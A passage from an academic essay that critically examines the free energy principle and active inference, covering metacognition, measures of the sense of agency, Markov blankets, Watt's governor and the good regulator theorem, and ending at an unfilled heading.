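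The definition of passive metacognition doesn't quite fit the equations. In the definition, the higher-level states can influence the lower-level ones only through the outer blanket, but in the equations they can do so directly. The clearer difference between passive and active metacognition is that only active metacognition has an inner blanket between the two levels.

### A number for the sense of agency

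Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define the sense of agency as the inner particle's joint belief about the outer particle's internal paths and actions. They measure its strength by mutual information, which is how much learning about one of these would tell the inner particle about the other:

D[ q₂(μ₁, a) ‖ q₂(μ₁) q₂(a) ]

Here μ₁ is the internal path of the outer particle, a is its active path, and q₂ is a belief that the inner particle encodes. The measure is zero if the internal path and the action are unrelated under this belief.

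Suppose the supervisor in the heating system assigns a probability of one half to the controller calling for heat. The table compares a supervisor whose model has a timer running the boiler with one whose model has the boiler following the controller nine times out of ten.

| Controller | Boiler | Belief: a timer runs the boiler | Belief: the boiler follows the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling | Firing | 0.25 | 0.45 |
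| Calling | Off | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Not calling | Firing | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Not calling | Off | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| **Mutual information** | | **0** | **0.368 nats** |

In both columns, the controller is calling with probability 0.5 and the boiler is firing with probability 0.5, so every combination would have probability 0.25 if the two were unrelated. The divergence of the last column from these values is 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.368. If the supervisor believed that the boiler always followed the controller, the divergence would rise to 0.693.

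The equation for the joint belief needs careful reading. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa write it as a product:

q₂(μ₁, a) = q₂(μ₁) × q₁(a)

The first factor is the supervisor's belief about the controller, and the second is the controller's belief about the boiler. If these are separate distributions, the measure is always zero, because multiplying them treats the controller and the boiler as independent. Suppose the controller is in fact calling, and so believes with probability 0.9 that the boiler is firing. The product then gives "calling and firing" and "not calling and firing" the same probability, 0.45.

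To get the last column of the table, the second factor has to change with the controller's state. It must be 0.9 for firing when the controller is calling and 0.1 when it isn't, which makes it a conditional probability, q(a | μ₁). Sandved-Smith and Da Costa probably intend this, since a different internal path encodes a different belief. But in the next step of the derivation, they replace the factor with p(a | s), the probability of the action given the outer sensory path. The measure is then zero again unless the sensory path also varies with the controller's state.

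Even on this reading, the measure gives strange results when the inner particle is confident. If the supervisor becomes 90% sure that the controller is calling, the mutual information drops from 0.368 to 0.146, and if it becomes certain, to zero. By this measure, someone who knew exactly what they intended would have no sense of agency when they did it. One could fix this by averaging over the intentions the person might have had, regardless of how likely they were. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa compare their measure to empowerment, which already works in a similar way because it measures how much an agent's possible actions could affect what it senses later.

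The same effect explains why the inner blanket helps. In passive metacognition, the higher-level states already encode a joint belief about actions and lower-level internal paths. But a strange particle has no noise, so its sensory path determines both, and the mutual information between them is zero. An inner blanket keeps information from the supervisor, which receives only what the controller sends it and so can stay uncertain about both. If the lower-level internal states were noisy, a passive particle could also have positive mutual information, so the inner blanket doesn't seem strictly necessary.

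A more basic problem is that mutual information doesn't distinguish causes from effects. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks and the patient feels it. The patient's internal states track the kick, so the mutual information could be high, but the patient doesn't feel that they caused the kick. An inner particle with active states could in principle learn what causes what. For example, the supervisor could switch the controller and check whether the boiler responds. But the formula doesn't measure whether the supervisor has learnt this.

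The measure also gives no information about experience. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, defines the sense of agency as a person's experience of controlling their actions and the effects of those actions on their surroundings. Few people would say that a heating system has this experience, even one that scores 0.368 on the measure.

### The squares task

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that their measure will correlate with people's behaviour in an experiment called the squares task. Perrykkad, Lawson and colleagues (2021) ran a version of it with 40 people in *The effect of uncertainty on prediction error in the action perception loop*. Each person moved a hidden mouse for 15 seconds while watching eight squares on a screen. All the squares moved and stopped with the mouse, but only one went in the same direction as the hand, and random jitter made that square harder to pick out.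 The person then said which square they controlled, or that they controlled none, which was the right answer in two of every 18 trials.

Perrykkad and colleagues tracked people's eyes to work out which square each person was considering, and measured prediction error as the difference between that square's movement and the hand's. The error fell fastest when the amount of jitter changed often, and when people went on to report control, whether or not the report was correct. A sense of agency therefore seems to depend on how well people can predict what they see, and it can be mistaken.

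As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the 2024 prediction. In *Modelling Agency Perception in a Multi-agent Context in Depression Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Marković and colleagues fitted an active inference model to a different experiment, in which depressed and non-depressed people rated how much control they and a simulated partner had over an outcome. *Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information* proposes a rival index of agency, which compares two predictive systems that get the same sensory input but differ in whether they have access to motor commands. A strange particle has no access to motor commands, so the two proposals start from opposite assumptions.

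The prediction would also be hard to test, because the formula is about the link between internal states and the person's own movements. In the squares task, people already know they are moving the mouse and have to discover the link between the mouse and a square. Researchers could treat the chosen square as one of the person's active states, but jitter from outside affects the square directly, which the definition of active states rules out. They could instead calculate the mutual information between hand and square, but that would test a different formula. In either case, the measure would need to predict people's reports better than prediction error already does.

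### The part that nothing represents

If a supervisor can represent a controller, a second supervisor could represent the first, and so on. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that the series must end, because each new level makes the model more complex and must improve its predictions enough to justify the added complexity. They conjecture that every such system has a "cognitive core", an innermost set of internal states that encodes beliefs but that the system has no beliefs about. They quote an earlier remark by Friston, Thornton and Clark that conceiving of what it is like to be oneself would take "the number of recursions I can physically entertain, plus one".

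Representation across a Markov blanket could run in both directions, but the conjecture assumes that only the inner side represents the outer. The supervisor's settings affect the controller, so the controller's states carry information about the supervisor. The controller could therefore have beliefs about the supervisor through the same pairing of states with probabilities that gives the supervisor beliefs about the controller. Both would then be represented, although neither would represent itself.

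Fields and colleagues prove a different limit, on completeness. According to their theorem, a finite system can't use a measuring process to determine everything about that same process. In their model, a process that reads m bits takes many more than m bits to build, so its readings can't reveal its full state. For one simple kind of process, the number of bits needed grows roughly as m² log₂ m, so a process that reads 8 bits takes about 192 bits to build.

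One component of a system also cannot fully work out what another does. For non-quantum systems, this follows from an older result by Edward Moore on black boxes, devices that an observer can study only through their inputs and outputs. No finite series of experiments can establish what such a device would do in every case. A box that has shown a green light after every sequence of button presses so far might show a red one after the next. Adding a supervisor doesn't help, because it can't fully work out what the controller does, and nothing inside the system can fully work out what the supervisor does.

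Fields and colleagues say that systems can still have models of themselves. Their theorem rules out building or confirming a complete self-model from observation. Some computer programs, for example, print their own complete source code because a programmer wrote them to do so, not because they inferred the code from observing their own execution.

They nevertheless conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", which is too strong. By their own account, models of the environment have the same limits. But an incomplete model can be right about what it covers. Someone who has never looked behind the fridge can still know where the kettle is. Similarly, a supervisor can learn that the boiler usually follows the controller without knowing everything about either, and a sense of agency needs only that sort of knowledge.

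### A self inferred like anything else

In *Why should any body have a self?* (2017), Hohwy and Michael explain self-representation without an inner blanket. They argue that to minimise prediction error, a brain has to model whatever causes its input, including causes inside the person. If a light keeps going dark, the bulb may be faulty or the person may be blinking. The blinking may come from fear or a puff of air. Someone who keeps leaving parties early might infer that they are becoming introverted or depressed, or that the parties have got worse.

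Over time, the model comes to include a network of interacting traits, desires and habits. Hohwy and Michael treat this network as the person's model of the self. Unlike mutual information, it distinguishes a blink caused by fear from one caused by a puff of air, even if the person feels both equally well.

It is less clear whether the self is the model or the causes that the model represents. Hohwy and Michael identify the self with the causes, and they count the model among them because people's beliefs about themselves affect what they do. In the introduction to *The self-evidencing agent*, Hohwy describes the self as the part of the larger model that represents causes originating within us. The difference matters when people are wrong about themselves. For example, an impatient man may sincerely believe he is patient. He is mistaken about who he is if his self consists of the causes of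 his behaviour, but if it is the part of his model that represents those causes, patience is in some sense part of his self. Identifying the self with the causes fits better with Hohwy's aim of making the self as real as other things we call real.

Hohwy and Michael also ask how a self-model can be accurate when it helps to produce the behaviour it represents. They answer that children learn models of what agents are like by watching other people, and then adjust their own behaviour to fit those models. A woman who thinks of herself as punctual may leave home early because of it, and so stay punctual. Her belief, like the cell's optimism about rich fluid, is accurate because her actions help to make it true. In the 2026 book, Hohwy adds that people can use action to test and clarify their self-models, and perhaps to change who they are.

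### "I can" and "I did"

Bruineberg objects that accounts like these take the agent's predictions for granted. Hohwy had proposed in 2007 that a movement feels like one's own when the sensations it brings match precise predictions. Bruineberg argues that if someone reaches for coffee because they predict having a cup in their hand, the prediction serves as an intention, and the theory leaves its origin unexplained.

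Bruineberg starts instead from skill, following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A footballer sees a gap between two defenders as something to run into, and a thirsty person sees a cup as something to drink from. These possibilities stand out because of what the person can do and what the situation calls for. On this view, people first experience themselves through the possibilities for action that stand out to them, which Merleau-Ponty called the "I can". Bruineberg argues that the free energy principle requires something similar, because an organism that survives by acting has to expect that it can act. This expectation is built into the structure of its model and need not be an explicit belief.

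Bruineberg is right that monitoring an action presupposes the ability to act. But a sense of agency concerns who caused an outcome, and the ability to act doesn't settle that. If two players kick the ball at the same moment and it goes in, both could have scored, and neither may know who did. The "I can" also needs to involve more than structure. The linkage in Watt's governor is built so that closing the valve slows the engine, but it would be odd to say that the governor expects to be able to slow it. Bruineberg would presumably answer that a governor lacks skills and needs. In that case, skills and needs are a large part of what makes something an agent.

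### Acting without a sense of agency

People can cause movements without feeling that they do. Users of a Ouija board often push the pointer while sincerely denying it. Arguably these movements aren't full actions, since nobody intends them, so skilled performance may be a better example. Fields and colleagues note that the self people describe in words tends to fade when they are absorbed in a task, and that musicians and athletes often get worse when they try to observe themselves while performing. Absorbed performers may still have a faint sense of control, but their skill doesn't seem to depend on thinking about it.

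Simulations suggest that an agent can manage without direct knowledge of its own actions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that know what they have just done with agents that have to infer it from what they observe. In two navigation tasks, the agents that had to infer their actions could perform about as well as the others. They still had beliefs about which actions they had taken, but the tasks didn't require them to represent their own internal states as the cause of those actions.

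There is also a logical reason to think agency comes before the sense of agency. The belief "I caused this" is true only if the believer did cause it, so holding the belief can't make it true. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues' *Active Inference* (2026) bases its minimal notion of agency on intentionality, rationality and explainability, and doesn't list a sense of agency as a separate criterion.

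A sense of agency can still make an agent more capable. In *Giving AI agents a sense of control facilitates reinforcement learning*, simulated agents that tracked how much control they had did better at switching between tasks than agents that didn't. *Salvaging the "sense of agency"* treats the sense of agency as a product of metacognition that helps people control their behaviour flexibly. A sense of agency may also affect whether people act at all. Pitliya and colleagues describe a reduced sense of agency as a primary symptom of depression. Someone who believes nothing they do makes a difference has little reason to try, so they are unlikely to find out that they are wrong.

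## Whether the inference is in the system or in its description

In the examples so far, whoever described the system chose its boundary and its model. An engineer counted the boiler as part of the heating system and the room as outside it, then paired the controller's states with probabilities about both. If the describer supplies both the boundary and the model, finding that a system gathers evidence for its model may show only that the description is internally consistent, and nothing about the system itself, including whether it is an agent.

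Some defenders of the free energy principle reply that the mathematics can be used to identify boundaries and beliefs that exist independently of the description. This reply has technical problems. A more modest reply is easier to defend, namely that a system's dynamics rule out many descriptions of it but never leave only one.

### Two kinds of Markov blanket

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s to simplify calculations on networks of variables. An arrow in such a network means that one variable, the child, depends directly on another, its parent. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Someone who knows the values of all of these can ignore the rest of the network when estimating the variable.

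*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are part of a scientist's model of a system, from "Friston blankets", which researchers treat as real boundaries between a thing and its surroundings.

Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows how much a statistical boundary can differ from a physical one. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's cortex can both make neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg then kicks. If a scientist takes the cortical command as the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child in the causal graph and the hammer is that child's other parent, so the hammer is part of the patient's Markov blanket. This is statistically correct, because once the neurons have fired, knowing whether the hammer struck helps to estimate whether the patient meant to kick, but it is absurd to treat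 the hammer as part of the patient's physical boundary.

Friston's best-known demonstration of blankets, from 2013, simulates a "primordial soup" of interacting particles. He took the eight most densely connected particles as internal states and calculated their blanket, which surrounded them like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the calculation counted only electrochemical influences and ignored the Newtonian forces also in the simulation. They add that the result is unsurprising, since most of the forces in the soup act only at short range.

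They conclude that supporters of the principle face a dilemma. If blankets are tools, the mathematics is sound but does not establish where agents end. Treating blankets as real boundaries requires further metaphysical premises, and the argument then depends mostly on those premises.

Once a scientist has chosen the variables, measurements can settle whether two of them are independent given a third, so blankets aren't imaginary even though they depend on that choice. The bigger problem is that there are too many blankets, because every variable in a network has one. Hohwy puts the evidentiary boundary at the sense organs, since the brain has to infer everything beyond them. But a single neuron also receives signals from the rest of the brain only through its synapses, so the same reasoning would put a boundary at the synapses. Anyone who wants one blanket to mark the edge of an agent needs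 a reason from outside the statistics to prefer it.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022), a commentary on the paper, accepts the distinction but denies that it is sharp. A scientist can start with a blanket as a tool and then add specific claims about mechanism, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. With each addition, the model represents more of the real boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues could answer that the additions then provide the explanation. Seth and colleagues reply that the blanket still contributes to it by specifying which parts of the model concern the boundary. That seems right, but it makes the blanket a useful part of a biological theory and not a substitute for one.

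Seth and colleagues also distinguish being a model from having one. Many systems are models of their surroundings in the sense that an observer can learn about one by examining the other. A system has a model if it uses the model to make inferences. They propose that claiming a system has a model is warranted if the claim leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. Force matching comes close to meeting this standard, since the idea that the brain makes noisy predictions of touch led Valè and colleagues to the extra variability in direct presses.

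### Testing the derivation step by step

These worries would matter less if the mathematics proved that anything with a blanket must behave as if it were making inferences, but for a long time it did not. According to *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a thesis by a collaborator of Friston's, the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations when the work began.

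Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, divide Friston's 2013 argument into six steps:

1. Write the system's motion in terms of how surprisal slopes from state to state.
2. Simplify this, so that internal and active states each depend only on the slope in their own direction.
3. Assert that internal states encode beliefs such that the same motion runs down the slope of free energy.
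4. Infer that the divergence between these beliefs and the exact posterior has no slope.
5. Infer that the divergence is zero.
6. Conclude that the internal states appear to have solved a problem of Bayesian inference.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 of the argument all fail in some of the simplest systems on which it can be tested, in which all influences are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

Biehl and colleagues also find that two definitions of a blanket are not equivalent. One is based on wiring, meaning which states directly influence which, while the other requires internal and external states to be statistically independent given the blanket's present state. One counterexample has a single variable of each kind and the same wiring as the cell described earlier. Each variable drifts back towards zero, and every variable that can influence it pushes it the other way. The internal and external variables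 still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket's state, calculated from the figures in the paper.

Suppose a cell's membrane was hot a minute ago and warmed both the cell's interior and the surrounding fluid, but has since cooled. Someone who sees only the cool membrane would learn something about the fluid by finding that the interior is warm. The membrane's present state doesn't statistically separate inside from outside, because both retain traces of its past.

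An example shows why step 5 fails. Suppose the encoded beliefs always put the temperature of the fluid 10 degrees too high, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The divergence from the exact posterior is then 10²/(2 × 5²) = 2 nats in every state. Because the divergence is constant, its gradient is zero, and the system moves exactly as it would if its beliefs were correct. The motion therefore can't show that the beliefs are accurate. Biehl and colleagues prove that the divergence can be arbitrarily large.

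Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of the criticisms are correct but "none confound the FEP". They restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket, and admit that early versions did not make this explicit. The restriction answers the counterexample about wiring, but it also means the principle no longer covers every system with the right wiring.

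To satisfy both definitions, the circulating part of the flow has to stay within certain groups of states. Biehl and colleagues show that one strong version of this condition leaves the four kinds of state in a chain: external, sensory, active, internal. Sensory states can then affect internal states only through active states, so it is doubtful that they should be called sensory. In a strange particle, by contrast, active states affect internal states only through sensory states. Friston and colleagues treat the chain as a special case that may be common in simple cells. In their general form, flow can circulate between active and internal states, and sensory states can then influence internal states directly.

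They call the point about divergence "unremarkable" and use it to distinguish exact from approximate inference. In the exact version, the divergence is zero only because the describer chose to read the internal states as encoding the posterior.

Later versions also tie the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, instead of the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that this avoids their counterexamples, but they consider it a different theory. The blanket fully determines the most likely internal state, so it is unclear why the belief should be attributed to the internal states and not to the blanket. A noisy system may also spend little time near its most likely internal state.

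### Averages and histories

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examine linear systems whose parts interact weakly and which, like living things, are out of equilibrium. They calculate that the principle's conditions hold only for a very narrow range of parameters. Systems that meet these conditions need a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in an organism. Aguilera and colleagues expect more complex systems to do worse, but they do not prove this.

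The most important objection from Aguilera and colleagues is that the free energy principle describes only how internal states change on average, given the present state of the Markov blanket. For example, many cells might have half-full receptors. In half of these cells the receptors are filling up and the internal chemistry is speeding up, while in the other half the receptors are emptying and the chemistry is slowing down. The average rate of change is zero, though every cell is changing. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with the claim that organisms maximise fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next.

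Replying to the critique in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that the earlier papers were ambiguous about the motion of a system's most likely state, but argue that the critique misreads how surprisal and free energy are related. In a second reply, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls the critique's derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. Sakthivadivel concedes that the state-based version is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a path-based one would restore the principle's explanatory power.

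The path-based version solves the problem about wiring. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its small steps. When a system is wired like a blanket, each step's probability may involve internal or external states but never both. So if the noise in each kind of state is independent, and the starting states are too, the inside and outside are independent given the blanket's full history. In the heat example, someone who knows that the membrane used to be hot learns nothing more about the fluid from the warm interior.

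Histories also help with the averages, because cells whose receptors are filling have a different history from cells whose receptors are emptying. But noisy systems can still depart from the most likely path. Friston and colleagues avoid this problem for strange particles only by assuming that the noise is negligible.

The path-based version therefore fixes the problem with the boundary but not the problem with attributing beliefs to the system. An internal path still carries no information about the outside that the blanket's history lacks, and someone still has to pair that path with a probability distribution. Whether the pairing describes anything the system does is a separate question, and a steam engine is a good example for examining it.

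### A governor that performs active inference

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's governor to argue that minds might work without representations. According to *When does a control system compute?* (2026), he held that "mere correlation does not make something a representation" and proposed asking whether explaining the system in representational terms is useful.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show that the governor also fits active inference. Let θ be the angle of the arms that hold the governor's balls, which rise as the engine speeds up, and let ω be the speed of the engine's flywheel. The flywheel obeys

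I × dω/dt = k cos θ − G

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in speed), k is a constant that relates the arms to the steam supply, and G is the load on the engine. The speed is steady at the angle θ₀ for which k cos θ₀ = G. Close to that angle,

dω/dt ≈ −(k/I) sin θ₀ × (θ − θ₀)

so the engine slows if the arms are too high and speeds up if they are too low.

Baltieri and colleagues then write a generative model "from the perspective of a governor". In this model, the observed angle is a hidden state x plus noise, and x returns to θ₀ at a rate α. The free energy, dropping constants, is

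F = ½ [ π_z (θ − μ)² + π_w (μ′ + α(μ − θ₀))² ]

where μ is the governor's estimate of x, μ′ is its estimate of how fast x is changing, and π_z and π_w are precisions. If α is very large, the second term forces μ to equal θ₀ almost at once. Acting to reduce F then means changing the engine's speed in proportion to −π_z (θ − θ₀). If π_z is set to k/I and the assumed effect of action on the angle to sin θ₀, this is exactly the equation for the flywheel.

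| In active inference | In the steam engine |
|---|---|
| Observation | angle of the arms, θ |
| Belief | angle at which the engine runs steadily, θ₀ |
| Prediction error | how far the arms are from that angle |
| Precision of the senses | k/I |
| Action | change in the engine's speed |

The governor's "belief" is strange because no observation changes it. It stays at θ₀ unless the load changes. The precision is even stranger, because it depends on the flywheel's moment of inertia. Suppose θ₀ is 60°, k/I is 2 per second squared, and the arms are 0.1 radians too high. The flywheel then slows by 0.17 radians per second each second. A flywheel with twice the moment of inertia slows half as fast, and an engineer would say it is harder to slow down. On the active inference reading, the governor has become half as confident in its sense of the angle, although nothing about the arms has changed.

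Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a "category mistake". The noise terms and the large value of α reflect a scientist's uncertainty and choices. Similarly, physicists use Coulomb's law without supposing that an electron calculates its distance from other electrons. Baltieri and colleagues also note that one could treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

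The match is also incomplete, because the model reproduces only one of the three equations that describe the linked system near its steady speed. It yields the flywheel's equation but not the two for how the arms respond to the engine.

The example shows that a successful description in terms of active inference isn't enough for a system to have a model, but it doesn't rule out that some systems have one. The governor fails the test that Seth and colleagues propose, because Newtonian mechanics already predicts everything it does. A brain could still pass if, for example, its neurons turned out to carry separate signals for predictions and errors, and changing one of these signals altered behaviour as the theory predicts.

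### Optimal for some prior

Supporters of active inference have cited the complete class theorem, a result in statistics that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to justify describing behaviour as optimal under some set of beliefs. The theorem concerns rules for choosing an action after an observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. According to the theorem, under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is the best one for an agent with some prior, or is a limit of such rules.

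The cell from the beginning has a receptor that is bound with probability 0.8 in rich fluid and 0.2 in poor fluid. Suppose that the cell can stay or leave, and that leaving rich fluid is as bad a mistake as staying in poor fluid. If it stays when the receptor is bound and leaves when it is empty, it makes a mistake 20% of the time in either fluid. This rule is optimal for any prior probability of rich fluid between 0.2 and 0.8. A cell that always stays, or a pebble lying in the fluid, also follows an optimal rule if the prior is 0.8 or more.

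The theorem doesn't identify the cell's belief, because different beliefs can produce the same behaviour if the cell also weighs its mistakes differently. When choosing whether to stay or leave, a cell that considers rich and poor fluid equally likely and both mistakes equally bad behaves exactly like one that gives rich fluid a probability of 0.9 but considers staying in poor fluid nine times as bad as leaving rich fluid.

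The theorem does rule out some behavior. A cell that left when its receptor was bound and stayed when the receptor was empty would be wrong 80% of the time in either fluid, so no prior would make that rule optimal. But if the describer may also choose the costs, the same cell can be described as acting sensibly on a preference for poor fluid. To show that a system really has a given prior, one would have to establish its costs independently or find the prior in its mechanism.

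### What "as if" commits Friston to

In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff argues that brains make probabilistic inferences only in idealised descriptions of them. Friston replies in *The Physics of 'As If'*, where he considers whether the generative model is an idealisation like the physicist's "spherical cow". He does not claim to have found a generative model in the mechanism.

Friston answers that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence and need not involve any approximation. An astronomer who treats the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity can describe its orbit exactly. Someone who wants to land there needs a finer description that includes the craters. Friston argues that, in the same way, the activity of large populations of neurons can be exactly described as inference, even if the activity of single neurons cannot. On this view, only the equivalence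 justifies the word "model".

Friston's position answers the charge that the description is false, but not the charge that it is uninformative. The equations for the governor also match those for inference exactly, under the assumptions that Baltieri and colleagues make. And if inference is a correct description of the neurons, a purely physical account of the same activity is equally correct, because the two are equivalent. Friston's position is consistent, but it can't be used to argue that brains have beliefs in a sense in which governors don't.

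### Beliefs that have to stay consistent

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that an observer attributes the beliefs, and ask which attributions the system allows. Their agent's current internal state determines its action, and that state and the next sensor reading together determine its next state. An observer assigns each internal state a set of possibilities for the environment, and an agent in that state counts as believing that one of them holds.

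The assignment must satisfy one condition. Take what the agent believes in its present state, and work out what someone with that belief could conclude after the agent's action and the next reading. The agent's next state must come with a belief that includes every possibility left open by that reasoning. It may include more, because Virgo and colleagues allow agents to forget. In symbols, if B(x) is the belief that goes with state x,

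update( B(x), action, reading ) ⊆ B( next state )

This is a simplified relative of Bayesian updating, in which possibilities have no probabilities and are either open or closed.

Suppose a room's temperature has four levels, from 1 to 4. An hour of heating raises it by one level and an hour without heating lowers it by one, within those limits. A timer with no sensor runs the heating every other hour. An observer could consistently say that the timer believes the room is at level 2 before each hour of heating and at level 3 before each hour without it, because heating a room at level 2 brings it to level 3. The observer could not say that the timer always believes the room is at level 2, because someone who believed that would expect level 3 after an hour of heating.

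The requirement therefore rules out some beliefs, given how the timer behaves. But it is lenient, because a device that senses nothing can meet it. It would be just as consistent to say that the timer believes the room is at level 1 before heating and at level 2 afterwards. One could even make any system meet the requirement by attributing to every state the belief that anything is possible.

### Every good regulator has a model

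In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Virgo and colleagues point out that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Since 1970, researchers in artificial life have built many machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues prove a more general theorem by defining a model in terms of beliefs.

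They first define success. The observer picks a good set, made up of the combined states of agent and environment that count as acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of states that the system never leaves once inside. For the timer, if levels 2 and 3 are good, this group contains "about to heat, level 2" and "about to rest, level 3".

An observer can read the belief map directly from the group. In each internal state, the agent counts as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the group pairs with that internal state. These beliefs stay consistent because the system never leaves the group, and the agent always believes that its goal is met because every state in the group is good. Virgo and colleagues also prove the converse, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way. The result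 holds whether the agent regulates its surroundings, as a thermostat does, or its own body temperature, and in both cases the model is of the environment.

A doorstop also passes. It has only one state, so it always believes that the door is somewhere in the acceptable range and will stay there. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the model trivial. A detective is at the other extreme, because each clue changes the detective's state and rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the way to separate such cases is by how far a system is "intertwined" with its environment, but they don't yet have a measure of this.

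In the room example, one possible measure is how many starting conditions lead to true beliefs. Suppose the timer is replaced with a thermostat that heats after any reading of level 1 or 2 and rests after any reading of level 3 or 4. The same beliefs suit it, with the room at level 2 before heating and level 3 before resting. Either device could start in eight combinations of internal state and temperature. The timer's beliefs are true when it starts in two of these and never become true when it starts in the other six. The thermostat's beliefs are true, or soon become true, from all eight. If someone opens a window and the room loses an extra level, the thermostat recovers but the timer's beliefs stay false indefinitely. This difference lies in the devices and not in the description, since both observers used the same boundary, goal and beliefs.

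Virgo and colleagues say that their theorem leaves the observer to choose which part of the world to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it is doing it. Even the distinction between agent and environment is mostly a matter of perspective, because the definition of success treats the two alike. An observer who wanted the room at levels 1 and 2 would attribute different beliefs to the same timer. Virgo and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. They also agree with Dennett that the patterns that make such predictions work are real.

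The theorem covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random systems is not straightforward. It resembles some versions of the free energy principle, in which a steady state plays a role similar to the theorem's set of states that the system never leaves. Virgo and colleagues don't know whether there is an exact relation between the two.

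They suggest several ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible boundary and goal together, or score them to find which fit best. Alternatively, biology might favour a particular goal, such as staying alive. The good set would then contain every state in which the system still exists, though a doorstop would also meet that criterion while it stayed intact.

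## Whether the loop is enough for agency

A doorstop counts as a good regulator because Virgo and colleagues' definition does not require it to do anything. The definition of a strange particle is more demanding, since the particle must act and its internal states must encode beliefs about its actions. One could therefore argue that this loop is enough for agency:

1. The system's internal states encode beliefs about its own actions.
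2. Its actions make those beliefs come true.
3. The beliefs favour outcomes that the system prefers and outcomes that bring it information.
4. Whatever does all this is an agent.

### Who holds which premise

Friston and colleagues supply the first three premises, usually with the qualification that strange particles only look as if they meet them. In one passage they drop the qualification and derive a notion of agency from the fact that "the particle has beliefs about its own actions". In another, they write that strange particles "look as if they have agency" because their actions realise the predictions of their beliefs. They also call the fish that believes its food is delivered "unaware it is the agent of its actions", and so assume that it is an agent. But they don't argue for premise 4, and in their abstract they claim only apparent agency.

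If the premises are qualified by "as if", the conclusion must be too. When an actor looks as if grief is making him weep, it follows only that he looks like a grieving man. Similarly, if a particle merely looks as if it meets the first three premises, it follows only that it looks like an agent. To show that it is one, somebody has to find the beliefs and preferences in the system.

Hohwy's position is less clear. The publisher's description of Hohwy's 2026 book equates being an agent with self-evidencing, which would make self-evidencing both necessary and sufficient for agency. In the abstract, Hohwy instead describes self-evidencing as something agents do by explaining their observations with a model of both the world and themselves. Self-evidencing is then trivially sufficient for agency, since only agents can do it, but one has to know that something is an agent before calling it self-evidencing.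 The argument in the introduction relies on the weaker claim that an agent must be a self-evidencing model. The book also has separate chapters on decisions and self-models, so Hohwy evidently thinks that human agency involves more than self-evidencing.

In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) imagine a creature that responds to surprise only by adjusting its internal states, for example by slowing its metabolism when food runs short. It might survive in a perfectly constant niche, but they write that such creatures would "fail to qualify as agents in any biologically relevant sense". Hohwy therefore seems to consider self-evidencing necessary for agency, but sufficient only for the "rudimentary" agency of the 2017 paper.

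Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, come closest to premise 4. They say one can think of anything with a Markov blanket as a "rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated)" agent that optimises the evidence for its own existence. But they put "agent" in quotation marks and warn against concluding that every such system is autonomous.

### How little premise 3 requires

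A conservative particle can satisfy premise 3 very easily, even though that premise seems to be what separates agents from other things. The particle described earlier, for example, swims left in two of its three possible sensory histories, which have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and right in the third. Swimming left has an expected free energy of 0.223 nats, which is an expected cost of 0.885 minus an expected information gain of 0.662. Swimming right has an expected cost of 1.609 and no expected information gain. The gain of 0.662 only reflects that two histories go with swimming left and one with swimming right, although it makes the particle seem to swim left partly out of curiosity.

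Friston and colleagues acknowledge that information gain may seem trivial in such particles. They reply that one may be able to redescribe a particle with noisy senses as conservative by counting the noise as part of the outside world. The equation would then apply to more particles, but their curiosity wouldn't be any more real.

A system can count as having preferences just as easily. Suppose someone replaces the boiler in the heating system with a cooler, so that a call for heat now chills the room. Once the room drops below the set temperature, the controller keeps calling for heat and the room keeps getting colder. Cold readings soon become typical. Since Friston and colleagues treat a particle's typical sensations as its preferred ones, the system now counts as preferring the cold, and its actions still bring about what it prefers. An engineer would say the system is broken because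 she knows what it is for, but premise 3 refers only to what it usually does.

### Four test cases

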